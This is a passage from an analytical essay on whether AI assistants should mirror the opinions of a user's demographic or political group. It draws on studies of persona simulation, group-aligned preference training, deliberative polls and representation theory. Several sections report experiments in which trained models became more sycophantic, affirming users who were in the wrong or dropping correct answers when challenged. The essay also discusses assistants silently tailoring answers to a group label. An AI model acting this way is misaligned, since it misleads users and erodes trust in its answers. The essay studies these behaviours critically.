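One possible reason is that much of the text about a group comes from people outside it. In *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 Americans and collected answers both from members of 16 groups and from outsiders imitating them. The imitations differed from what members wrote, so people misjudge other groups too. Research cited in Wang's European study found that raters largely agreed about national characters, even though their ratings didn't match the average traits of those populations.

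Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson then asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as members of the groups. On political questions, the models' answers as a non-binary person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 32 of 48 comparisons. The same was true in 27 comparisons for Generation Z and 15 for White people. When speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members. In 100 replies, GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the answer scale.

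These models are old, but the researchers expect newer ones trained in the same way to share both faults. In the 2026 experiments, models understated the differences between groups, which suggests that they still portray groups poorly. Those experiments did not test whether current models still sound like outsiders.

### Training a model on a group's answers

Developers could try to improve that picture with real survey data. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, using the Pew survey answers in OpinionQA. They defined 13 groups by party, gender, education, income or marital status, and turned the answers into training material as follows.

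1. A language model rewrites each survey question as a message a user might send, raising the topic without stating an opinion. It also writes replies that argue for each answer option. A judge model labels the replies, and the researchers discard any that refuse or hedge.
2. The researchers find each group's modal answer. They drop questions on which all the groups being compared, such as Democrats and Republicans, share the same one.
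3. They form pairs of replies. The reply arguing for the modal answer counts as preferred, and a reply arguing for any other option counts as rejected. Each question gives 30 pairs per group, which comes to 28,170 pairs for each party.
4. They train a model on one group's pairs and test it on 265 questions that were not in the training set.

A 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority produce the same kind of training pairs. In ordinary preference training, a minority of raters at least narrows the gap between the answers' scores. Under this procedure, a position held by a third of Democrats would appear only in rejected answers. Balanced answers never appear because the first step removes them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they discard disagreement within groups. They aimed to match a group's most common stance, which is a narrower goal than representing its members.

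The study compared three methods on four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The simplest method, an identity cue, adds a line to the prompt saying which group the user belongs to. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the preferred replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones while keeping the model close to its starting point.

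Before training, the models picked a group's most common answer on about 40 percent of the test questions, averaged over all groups and models. The line in the prompt raised this to 41 percent, fine-tuning to 45 and DPO to 47. DPO's gains were uneven, as these averages over the four models in Zhao and colleagues show.

| Group | Modal answer chosen before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
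| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |
| Never married | 40% | 49% |
| Married or partnered | 40% | 45% |

Groups defined by education or income also gained, but the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody has tested why the other groups differ. The original models already leaned toward Democrats' answers, which may have made Republican answers harder to teach. Some groups may also be more divided than others.

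Even a model that picks the most common answer among Democrats 53 percent of the time predicts an individual Democrat's answer poorly. If 60 percent of Democrats hold the most common answer, the model picks it and the user holds it only about 32 percent of the time (0.53 × 0.6). Otherwise, they agree only when the model misses the group's most common answer and happens to pick the less common one the user holds.

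### Side effects on sycophancy

Training a model on one audience's opinions might also make it more sycophantic in general. Zhao and colleagues tested this with seven measures. Some used forum posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong, and scored how warmly the model affirmed the poster, how much it hedged and how far it accepted the poster's account. Others used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. The posts and questions did not name a group.

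After DPO, Republican-trained models affirmed forum authors who were in the wrong less than the original models did in all four cases, while Democrat-trained models affirmed them more in three of the four. The gap between the two groups was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Yet when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Democrat-trained models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often, on 10 percent of questions compared with 13 percent for Republican-trained models. On four of the seven measures, differences between groups were no larger than chance would produce.

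Averaging the seven measures would hide between half and seven-tenths of this movement, depending on the method, because increases and decreases offset each other. An auditor who saw only the average would report no change for 9 of the 52 DPO models in which at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Some of the movement may not be sycophancy. One forum poster had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. A model trained on Democrats' survey answers questioned the decision but called him a concerned parent, while one trained on Republicans' answers sided with him in a cooler tone. The most similar training question was about how much emphasis there is on encouraging girls, and the two parties' most common answers differed. The models may have applied a moral view learned from the survey rather than deferred to the poster, a possibility Zhao and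 colleagues raise. They also trained each model only once, so chance variation in training could explain some of the differences. Training models on randomly divided groups of respondents would show how much.

### Steering the model that scores replies

Developers might instead work on the reward model, which scores replies in place of human raters during preference training. If it could score replies as a given group would, developers could use it to train an assistant for that group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested whether seven publicly available reward models could do this. It specified the target group to each model through a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in.

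None of the three reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most reward models matched the group better without the added text. The effects were statistically significant but very small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), which can happen when a test covers many comparisons. Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a developer who adds to a reward model's prompt that the user is a Democrat can't assume its scores reflect what Democrats would prefer.

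### Dissenters, and where group data help

Over several issues, most members of a group will disagree with its majority at least once. If 60 percent of members hold the majority view on each of five issues, and opinions on those issues are independent, 92 percent disagree at least once. In the two-wing example, 70 percent do. An assistant that answers from the group label will misjudge nearly every regular user sooner or later, and some of them constantly. A user who doesn't know about the saved note has no reason to suspect that the answer was tailored to someone with different views. Users should be able to correct the guess by stating an opinion, though the experiments with mismatched records suggest that this sometimes won't work.

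Group data are most useful for questions about groups. If a user asks how Democrats divide over a basic income, an assistant with survey figures can answer better than one working from a general impression. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to estimate how a country's people had answered questions in the World Values Survey. For China, the average match with the real distributions was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models to answer as people from China raised it to 0.84, and adding five examples of real Chinese answer distributions raised it to 0.86. For Germany, adding examples did not improve the match beyond what naming the country achieved. Writing the prompts in the local language improved the match for both countries.

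Models can get better at predicting a group's average opinion without becoming useful for predicting what individual members think. In Wang's European study, adding the country's name to a short profile raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but predictions of individual answers were still nearly useless. Even for the averages, the mean of neighboring countries' survey results was closer to the real levels than the models' estimates were.

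A label can also be a good guide to an individual when the question is closely tied to party, as with a presidential vote, and it can indicate something about a person's circumstances. For example, a user's income is a good guide to whether they own shares, and it affects what an extra $12,000 a year would mean to them. An assistant could use the user's income to decide which effects of the payment to explain, without assuming that the user wants the payment.

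## What can be said for reflecting the opinions of a user's group?

Reporting a group's opinion is uncontroversial when the user asks for it. A pastor may want to know how her congregation would take a sermon in favor of a basic income. A campaign may need a leaflet for retired farmers, and a pollster may want to try a questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying real ones. These tasks call for accuracy about the group, so an assistant would fail at them if it gave its own view or what the group might think after a weekend of deliberation. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues this accuracy with data on how real people's values are distributed on each question. It criticizes an earlier method that combined several models, each meant to represent one community, because it is hard to check that each model does so.

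In those cases, users know whose opinion they are getting. A young Democrat who asks about the $1,000 payment doesn't know this if the assistant presents the majority view among Democrats simply as the answer. Defenders of this unrequested mirroring can still appeal to fairness between groups, loyalty to the user, people's limited time, and culture.

### Every default already suits somebody

An assistant that ignores who is asking will still give answers that are closer to some groups' opinions than to others'. Santurkar and colleagues count even a refusal as expressing an opinion. Liu and colleagues compared models' default answers with survey results from 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had a match score of 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar, and its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion. Countries with opinions near the world average are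 easier to match, so the researchers also measured how well that average matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the world average did, but it matched most countries less well, particularly developing ones.

These defaults depend on choices that developers could have made differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models differ depending on who rates the training responses, which rating scale they use and how developers combine conflicting ratings. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, note that fewer than 100 people have typically supplied the ratings, and call the result the "tyranny of the crowdworker". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "Silicon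 Valley default". On this view, users whose opinions resemble the raters' already have a personalized assistant, and adapting to other users would extend the same service to them. No single set of answers on abortion can agree with both Democrats and Republicans, but Kirk and colleagues note that a model that adapts to its user can match many sets of preferences at once.

However, mirroring changes who hears each view. A conservative who complains that assistants lean left may want conservative arguments to get a fair hearing, including from people who aren't conservatives. An assistant that gives Republican answers to Republicans and Democratic answers to Democrats prevents this. It also fails to reflect the views of dissenters within a group, much as the old default failed to reflect the views of the group. And developers have to choose which of a user's groups to mirror, since a 24-year-old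 Democrat may also be a Catholic, a Texan and a small-business owner.

A defender can reply that much advice has no neutral version. Someone deciding whether to move an aging parent into a nursing home gets little from a list of positions, and any recommendation will weigh family duty against independence in a way that suits some cultures better than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) makes a similar point about career advice and social dilemmas, where models often take a stance that the user may not share. But this is a reason for the assistant to learn the user's own values, by asking where it can, rather than guess them from a group label. For the $1,000 question, fairness between groups mainly requires that the model present each large group's case accurately and in terms its members would recognize, whoever is asking.

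### Should an assistant speak for its user?

A tenant who sends a lawyer to a hearing expects the lawyer to argue the tenant's side, whatever the lawyer thinks of it. Political theorists call a representative who works this way a delegate. A trustee instead does what they judge best for the people they represent. If an assistant is its user's delegate, it should not try to improve the user's opinions. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) takes this idea furthest, proposing that every citizen have an AI agent trained to reflect their political views, and that these agents vote on all legislation.

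Edmund Burke gave the classic defense of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on November 3, 1774, after the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other new member had endorsed binding instructions from voters. Burke answered that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. He argued that lawmaking was a matter of reason, and that instructions let people 300 miles away settle the outcome before the debate began. He also argued that Parliament had to seek the good of the whole nation, which no single city's instructions could define.

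These reasons don't fully apply to an assistant. It does not legislate for a nation, and the user who asks about the $1,000 payment is present for the whole discussion. Burke objected to people deciding without hearing the arguments, which is, if anything, a reason to give the user the arguments. He also conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail, and much of what people ask an assistant to do is a matter of will. Voters could also hold Burke accountable, and he withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol after they turned against him. Users can abandon an assistant because of a judgment it made, but only if they notice the judgment.

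Later theorists doubted that representatives must choose between the two roles. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to them. Representatives may go against people's wishes if they explain why and don't do so habitually. Jane Mansbridge, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), pointed out that many legislators try to please the voters of the next election instead of keeping promises from the last one. These legislators have to predict what voters will think by then, and they have time to influence it. She proposed judging this relationship partly by whether legislators educate voters or manipulate them. An assistant trained on users' ratings is in a similar position, because its responses score well when users approve of them after reading them. Pitkin's standard would allow the assistant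 to disagree with a user if it gave its reasons, whereas a strict delegate could not disagree.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then asked four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, to vote on their behalf as delegates and as trustees. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how a yes and a no would affect the person in the short and long run, and the option with the higher weighted total became its vote. On issues that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, delegate votes cast on behalf of Republican voters matched the model's default position 19 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for trustee votes weighted toward the long run. For Democratic voters, the share fell from 92 to 86 percent.

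On five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, the trustee role raised agreement with the experts among Republican profiles from 68 to 87 percent. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of a trustee. But every model's default already matched the experts on all five, so a model that shifted toward its default would have produced both results. And because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them which vote they preferred. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a model's judgment of what is in a conservative's interest.

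It does not follow that the assistant should answer as a delegate. A delegate speaks for someone to somebody else. An assistant does this when it writes to a landlord, responds to a public consultation or negotiates a price, and it should then present the user's case as the user sees it. But a user who asks whether the $1,000 payment is a good idea wants advice, and hearing their own opinion repeated is little use as advice. A delegate also acts on instructions, and "Democrat, 24" is not an instruction. If this user wanted a letter to their member of Congress, a delegate would write that the payment wastes public money, because that is what the user said, regardless of what most young Democrats think.

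### Group opinion as a shortcut

Most people don't have time to study a universal basic income. If they would end up agreeing with their group anyway, an assistant that gives them the group's answer saves them the effort. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) provides well-known evidence that something like this can work. In November 1988, Californians voted on 29 ballot measures, five of them on insurance reform. The Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* lists insurers, trial lawyers and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader among the sponsors of those five.

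Lupia, a political scientist, surveyed voters as they left the polls. He tested what they knew about the contents of the five measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted almost like those who knew both, with average votes less than 3 percentage points apart on every measure. Voters who knew neither differed from those who knew both by 8 to 49 points. The scoring was lenient, since a blank could count as a correct "no". Scoring only marked answers widens the gap between the first two groups to between 3 and 8 points, but the pattern remains.

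Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), a set of slides based on his book with Mathew McCubbins, defines a competent voter as one who makes the same choice she would make with more information. That is close to the definition of a considered judgment. In the argument from shortcuts, therefore, considered judgment is the goal, and the group's opinion is a way to reach it with less effort.

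The slides also give conditions for a shortcut to work. In the basic model, a speaker tells a listener which of two options is better for her, and may lie. Without an outside check, such as a penalty for lying, she follows the advice only if she thinks the speaker may know something she doesn't and is more likely than not to share her interests. When she knows too little to choose well alone, the shortcut works only if she is also right about the speaker.

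A group's members often know too little about an issue for their opinion to be a good guide. Insurers had money at stake and good reason to study the measures, so their endorsement was informative even to voters who took it as a reason to vote the other way. Most young Democrats have probably not studied the $1,000 payment, and if many of them took their opinion from the group, the number who hold it is little evidence that it's right. Lupia's voters also knew whose position they were using, but if an assistant presents the majority view as its own conclusion, the user can't consider whether the majority shares their interests.

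Party endorsements can also lead people to support policies they would otherwise reject. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave strongly partisan college students an invented news report about a state welfare plan. The generous version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with food stamps, full medical insurance and job training. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with partial medical insurance and no food stamps or job training. The report said either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. Students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). The table gives Cohen's averages.

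| Plan and party backing it | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberal students preferred a stringent plan endorsed by Democrats to a generous one endorsed by Republicans, and conservative students preferred a generous Republican-backed plan to a stringent Democratic one. In follow-up studies without endorsements, liberals favored the generous plan and conservatives the stringent one, so the students could tell the plans apart. In one follow-up, conservatives who saw endorsements remembered about as many details of the plan as those who didn't. Yet students in the first study rated the plan's details and their own philosophy of government as far more important to their opinion than what the typical Democrat or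 Republican believes.

Cohen analyzed only 72 students in that study, chosen for their strong views. A defender of shortcuts could add that it is sometimes reasonable to trust one's party over one's own reading of a news report. But these students thought they were judging the plan on its contents, so they had no reason to ask whether their trust was justified.

Later research suggests that facts can weaken a party's influence on its supporters' opinions. In a study described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Democrats supported whichever tax their party favored, sales or income, until the researchers explained that sales taxes take a larger share of poorer people's income. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which policy information reduced the influence of party endorsements, but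 effortful thinking by itself did not. The NOMIS Foundation's summary of that work, *Policy over party* (2026), cautions that some people may use the information to work out which position fits their group.

An assistant can provide such information in seconds, which removes much of the need for a shortcut. If a user still wants one, the assistant can tell them that most Democrats favor the payment and name some well-informed supporters and opponents. The user can then decide how much weight to give those endorsements.

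### Questions that depend on membership

Some questions can't be answered without knowing which community the person belongs to. For example, how long a widow should mourn depends on her religion. Islamic law sets a period of four months and ten days for most widows, while Jewish practice has seven days of intense mourning for a spouse, then a less strict period up to the thirtieth day. A survey of every religion's rules would be little help to a woman who has said she is Muslim. Kirk and colleagues cite a less obvious case, in which WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, answered "what does a wedding look like?" mainly with Western and American reference points.

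Communitarian philosophers extend the point from customs to moral judgment in general. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel criticized the idea of a self that exists before its attachments and chooses among them. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that people work out how to live from within traditions and roles they did not choose, such as those of a daughter or a citizen. If they are right, an assistant could not find a user's real judgment by setting aside the user's religion, because no self would remain to make that judgment. An assistant that treated Catholicism as a bias to correct would misunderstand what a Catholic's considered judgment is.

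Yet a tradition is not the same as the opinions of its members. The Catholic Church forbids artificial contraception, but most American Catholics see nothing wrong with it. An assistant that gave the most common view among them would misinform a Catholic who asked what the Church requires. MacIntyre described a living tradition as an argument that continues over generations, partly about the tradition's own purposes. Members reason within the tradition by taking part in that argument, and polling them is no substitute. An assistant can help both the tradition and the user's considered judgment by explaining the teaching, the reasons behind it and the disagreements among believers.

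The argument from culture also depends on the user having made their membership relevant. The widow did this by mentioning her religion when she asked about mourning. An assistant that inferred a religion from someone's name would risk what Kirk and colleagues call essentialism and profiling, which includes categorizing people without their consent. The argument is weaker for party membership because, although a party is a community for some people, being a Democrat doesn't require holding a particular view on a basic income.

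### How far should personalization go?

Kirk and colleagues think that adapting to users can respect their values and give them more control, but can also reinforce their biases and divide society. They propose three tiers of limits. The law sets the outermost limits, which rule out things like incitement to genocide for every user. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits on behavior that is risky or disputed. Users can adjust whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

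In their scheme, Kirk and colleagues let developers decide whether an assistant may mirror a user's politics, without saying what developers should decide. They expect that one company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values while another allows only centrist positions. They also don't assume that users would endorse the adapted answers on reflection, particularly when a model infers preferences that users haven't stated.

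In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models may freely adapt style, tone and level of detail to the user, but should keep factual accuracy and safety information the same for everyone. They may adapt on value-laden topics only with transparency, user control and active measures against reinforcing harmful patterns. The principle is that models can personalize behavior that mainly affects the user, but should treat everyone the same when their behavior affects others. Political opinions fit this scheme awkwardly because, unlike a taste for short answers, opinions on a $3 trillion program turn into votes on other people's taxes and incomes. By that principle, mirroring on the $1,000 question should face stricter limits than Gârbacea sets for value-laden topics.

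One objection is that personalized models could manipulate people. Gârbacea replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. A shared default does influence people, but researchers and journalists can examine it much more easily than a slant that varies with each user's history. Gârbacea concedes that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to revise those preferences. The proposed remedy is to satisfy preferences only as far as a requirement to show users diverse viewpoints allows, and many users may want such diversity anyway. An assistant that met this requirement on political questions would do more than mirror the opinions of a user's group.

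Diversity across all users would not be enough, because a model can be pluralistic over a whole population and still agree with each individual, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out. The paper proposes three behaviors in conversation: marking the limits of the perspective behind an answer, making value conflicts explicit, and changing position on principled grounds instead of under pressure. With the user who dislikes unconditional cash, an assistant could start with the cost of the payment, because this user worries about waste. It would also explain why most young Democrats support the payment anyway, and give a Republican the same cost figures.

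## How do opinions change when people deliberate?

To help a user reach a considered judgment, a developer needs some idea of how opinions change when people learn more, hear the other side and have time to think. Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, because their organizers try to provide these conditions and measure the same people's opinions before and after.

Fishkin and colleagues give two reasons why people seldom deliberate unprompted. One opinion among millions hardly affects what a government does, so few people have much reason to spend an evening studying a basic income. People also tend to talk politics with those who agree with them. In a group of a dozen, each opinion carries more weight, and other members may ask someone to explain theirs. A deliberative poll creates that situation in five steps.

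1. Pollsters recruit a random sample and survey it before anyone has seen any material. Where possible, they also recruit a control group, which answers the same questions at the same two times and does nothing in between.
2. The organizers write a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks it for balance and accuracy.
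3. The participants meet, usually over a long weekend. The organizers assign them at random to small groups. Each group has a moderator, who brings up the arguments on both sides and gives no hint of their own view.
4. Each group agrees on questions to ask, and a panel of experts with differing views answers them in front of the whole sample.
5. The participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. At no point do they vote or raise their hands.

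The control group shows how much opinions would have moved anyway, whether because of the news or because answering a question once made people think about it. Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier work that separated the reading from the discussion. In that work, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, the organizers of America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas, and all but three completed the weekend. The control group had 844 members. Participants met in groups of about 13 for 90-minute sessions and discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

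Fishkin and colleagues focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. Each had to have at least 15 percent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other. Most party members who took a side also had to lean the same way as their party's extreme members. The table gives the average ratings that Fishkin and colleagues report for eight of the 26.

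| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
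| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Over the weekend of deliberation, Republicans moved most on immigration. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats moved most on expensive economic programs, partly because they worried about the national debt. Their support for the newborns' bond, a centerpiece of one Democratic candidate's presidential campaign, fell from 62 to 21 percent. An assistant that gave Democrats their party's usual answer that summer would have endorsed the bond to people likely to turn against it after studying it.

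The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues call this depolarization, but the parties didn't always move toward each other. Support for the minimum wage increase and the newborns' bond fell in both parties, and the gap narrowed because Democratic support started higher and fell further. Both parties became more supportive of the trade agreement. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly.

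On each of the 26 proposals, participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved, on average, toward the other side. Some of this movement would be expected even without deliberation, since a person at 10 can only stay there or come down. But the same limit applied to the control group, and on every proposal the deliberators who started at the extremes moved significantly more than the controls who did.

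Participants' feelings toward the other party also warmed over the weekend, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, according to *America in One Room*, a summary by NORC, the research organization that recruited the voters. Their score on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 percent, while the control group's rose by one point, according to the organizers' summary, also titled *America in One Room*.

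Support for a universal basic income fell from 17 to 10 percent. The proposal wasn't among the 26 polarized ones, presumably because it lacked a majority even among Democrats. Over the same weekend, support for extending a tax credit for low-income workers to more middle-class workers rose from 73 to 81 percent, so participants did not simply turn against spending public money on people's incomes. In the 2021 poll of young adults, support for the $1,000 grants, the same kind of policy as a basic income, barely moved. Support in the two polls ended almost 50 points apart, about as far apart as it began, so deliberation did not lead both samples to a common answer that an assistant could treat as the informed one.

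### What lasted and what faded

The organizers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, about ten months later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 over the weekend but was back down to 4.34 by July. About 70 percent of the shift on immigration and 85 percent of the shift on the economy had disappeared. The remaining effects also seem to vanish when the participants are compared with the control group.

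Health care looks like an exception, because the average fell from 4.03 to 3.79 and was still 3.81 in July. But the July survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed opinions on health care among people who never went to Dallas.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal matters little if the purpose is to advise a government, which needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. It matters more when the aim is to find one person's considered judgment, and it has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have returned to their usual friends and news, forgotten the arguments, and resumed opinions they had never properly examined. In that case, the answer they gave on Sunday better represents their considered judgment. Alternatively, the mood of the weekend and the people in the room may have influenced Sunday's answer, and participants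 reconsidered it later. Asking them in July for the best argument against their current view would help to distinguish these explanations. A participant who could still give that argument but had returned to their old opinion would have a considered judgment different from the one the poll recorded.

The effects on voting lasted longer. A year after the weekend, deliberators differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they did vote. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to deliberation leaving people more engaged in politics, even after their opinions on particular policies had drifted back. The project's web page, *America in One Room*, lists 463 deliberators and 710 controls who answered the election follow-up, so 11 percent of the deliberators and 16 percent of the controls had dropped out.

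### Opinion mixing

It is hard to tell from a change in the average whose opinions changed. Suppose three people rate the $1,000 payment at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 before a weekend of deliberation and at 3, 6 and 9 afterwards. The average rises from 5 to 6, and everyone has moved up by one point. In a second group, people who start at 2, 5 and 8 finish at 7, 5 and 6. Their average also rises from 5 to 6, but the first person has moved up five points and now likes the payment most, the second hasn't moved, and the third has moved down two points.

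Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this kind of reshuffling opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / (all pairs)

In the first group, all three pairs keep their order, so τ = 3/3 = 1. In the second, the person who started at 2 overtakes both of the others and only the other pair keeps its order, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. A lower τ means more mixing. Mixing can occur even when a poll shows no change. If the ratings 2, 5 and 8 become 8, 2 and 5, the average and spread stay the same although all three people have changed their minds.

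Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford University ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on how to govern shared virtual worlds, had 6,342 deliberators and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. Its median τ over 71 questions was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for controls. The 2023 poll, on AI chatbots, had 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls who completed both surveys. Its median τ over 44 questions was 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for controls. Deliberators' opinions mixed more than controls' on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023.

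The difference is consistent but small. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, which was about 62 percent for deliberators and 65 percent for controls in 2022, and about 66 and 69 percent in 2023. Deliberation therefore changed the order of two or three more pairs in every hundred, while about a third of the pairs in the control groups changed order without it.

Opinions changed this much even among people who only answered a survey twice, which is a problem for any assistant that echoes stated opinions. Many people seem to have no settled opinion on a subject as unfamiliar as the rules for virtual worlds. Their answers about abortion would probably change less.

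Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing may be a sign that participants engaged with the arguments, since people who merely drift toward the group's average keep their order. But participants who became confused or answered at random would also lower τ. Deliberators did become less likely to say they had no opinion, which suggests that confusion and random answers don't explain all of the mixing. In 2022, the share of no-opinion answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among deliberators and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent among controls. Deliberators also moved further apart on some questions. Their opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022, compared with 2 in the control group, but on only 4 of 44 in 2023.

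The average result is therefore of little use to the young Democrat with doubts about unconditional cash. Among the young adults polled in 2021, support fell from 60 to 57 percent, which could mean that 3 people in every 100 changed sides, or that 83 did, with 43 supporters dropping their support and all 40 of the others becoming supporters. Even someone who knew exactly how support among young Democrats changes on average could not say whether this user would come to support the payment or grow surer that it is wasteful. The user would have to go through the arguments to find out.

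### When discussion makes groups more extreme

Discussion can also entrench people's views. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that deliberation usually moves a group further in the direction it was already leaning. He gave two main causes. If most members favor something, most of the arguments they hear will favor it too. Members also compare their views with each other's, and many adjust their position to stay in good standing with the group.

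Sunstein later tested this in Colorado with David Schkade and Reid Hastie (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave anonymously. Members of each group also agreed more with one another afterward.

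Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes both causes. The briefing and expert panels supply arguments that a one-sided group would lack, random assignment puts Democrats and Republicans in the same groups, and private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. The Dallas results support this reply, at least for a carefully run weekend with mixed groups, but they don't justify discussion in general. An assistant that mirrors its user could also end up giving them arguments for only one side.

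Goyal and colleagues cite a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023) that covers eighty papers. Roughly as many of those papers reported that deliberation increased polarization as reported that it reduced it. This may be because the effect depends on who takes part and how the organizers run the discussion. Researchers also measure polarization in different ways. If opinions within a population spread out while the parties' averages converge, a researcher who measures the spread will record more polarization, and one who measures the gap between the parties will record less.

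### Who does the persuading?

People in a mixed group can still change their minds for poor reasons. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, argued in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (2015) that participants change their opinions partly because other participants persuade them. If so, a person's opinion at the end of the weekend may depend on which strangers happened to share their table.

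Goyal and colleagues found a pattern like this in the 2021 poll of young adults, which covered eight proposals. They used language models to label 6,232 statements from 116 small groups as supporting the proposal (2), neutral (1) or opposing it (0). They then compared the average for each discussion with the change in the group's opinions. When the average was one point higher, opinions moved about 1.6 points further toward support on the 0-to-10 scale. On a typical proposal, 28 percent of a group's members said nothing, and their opinions moved about 1.2 points further toward support for the same difference in the average.

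This doesn't prove that the discussion caused the change. The briefing may have changed people's minds before the discussion, and they may then have expressed their new opinions in it. Goyal and colleagues allowed for each group's initial opinions, but they didn't measure opinions between the briefing and the discussion.

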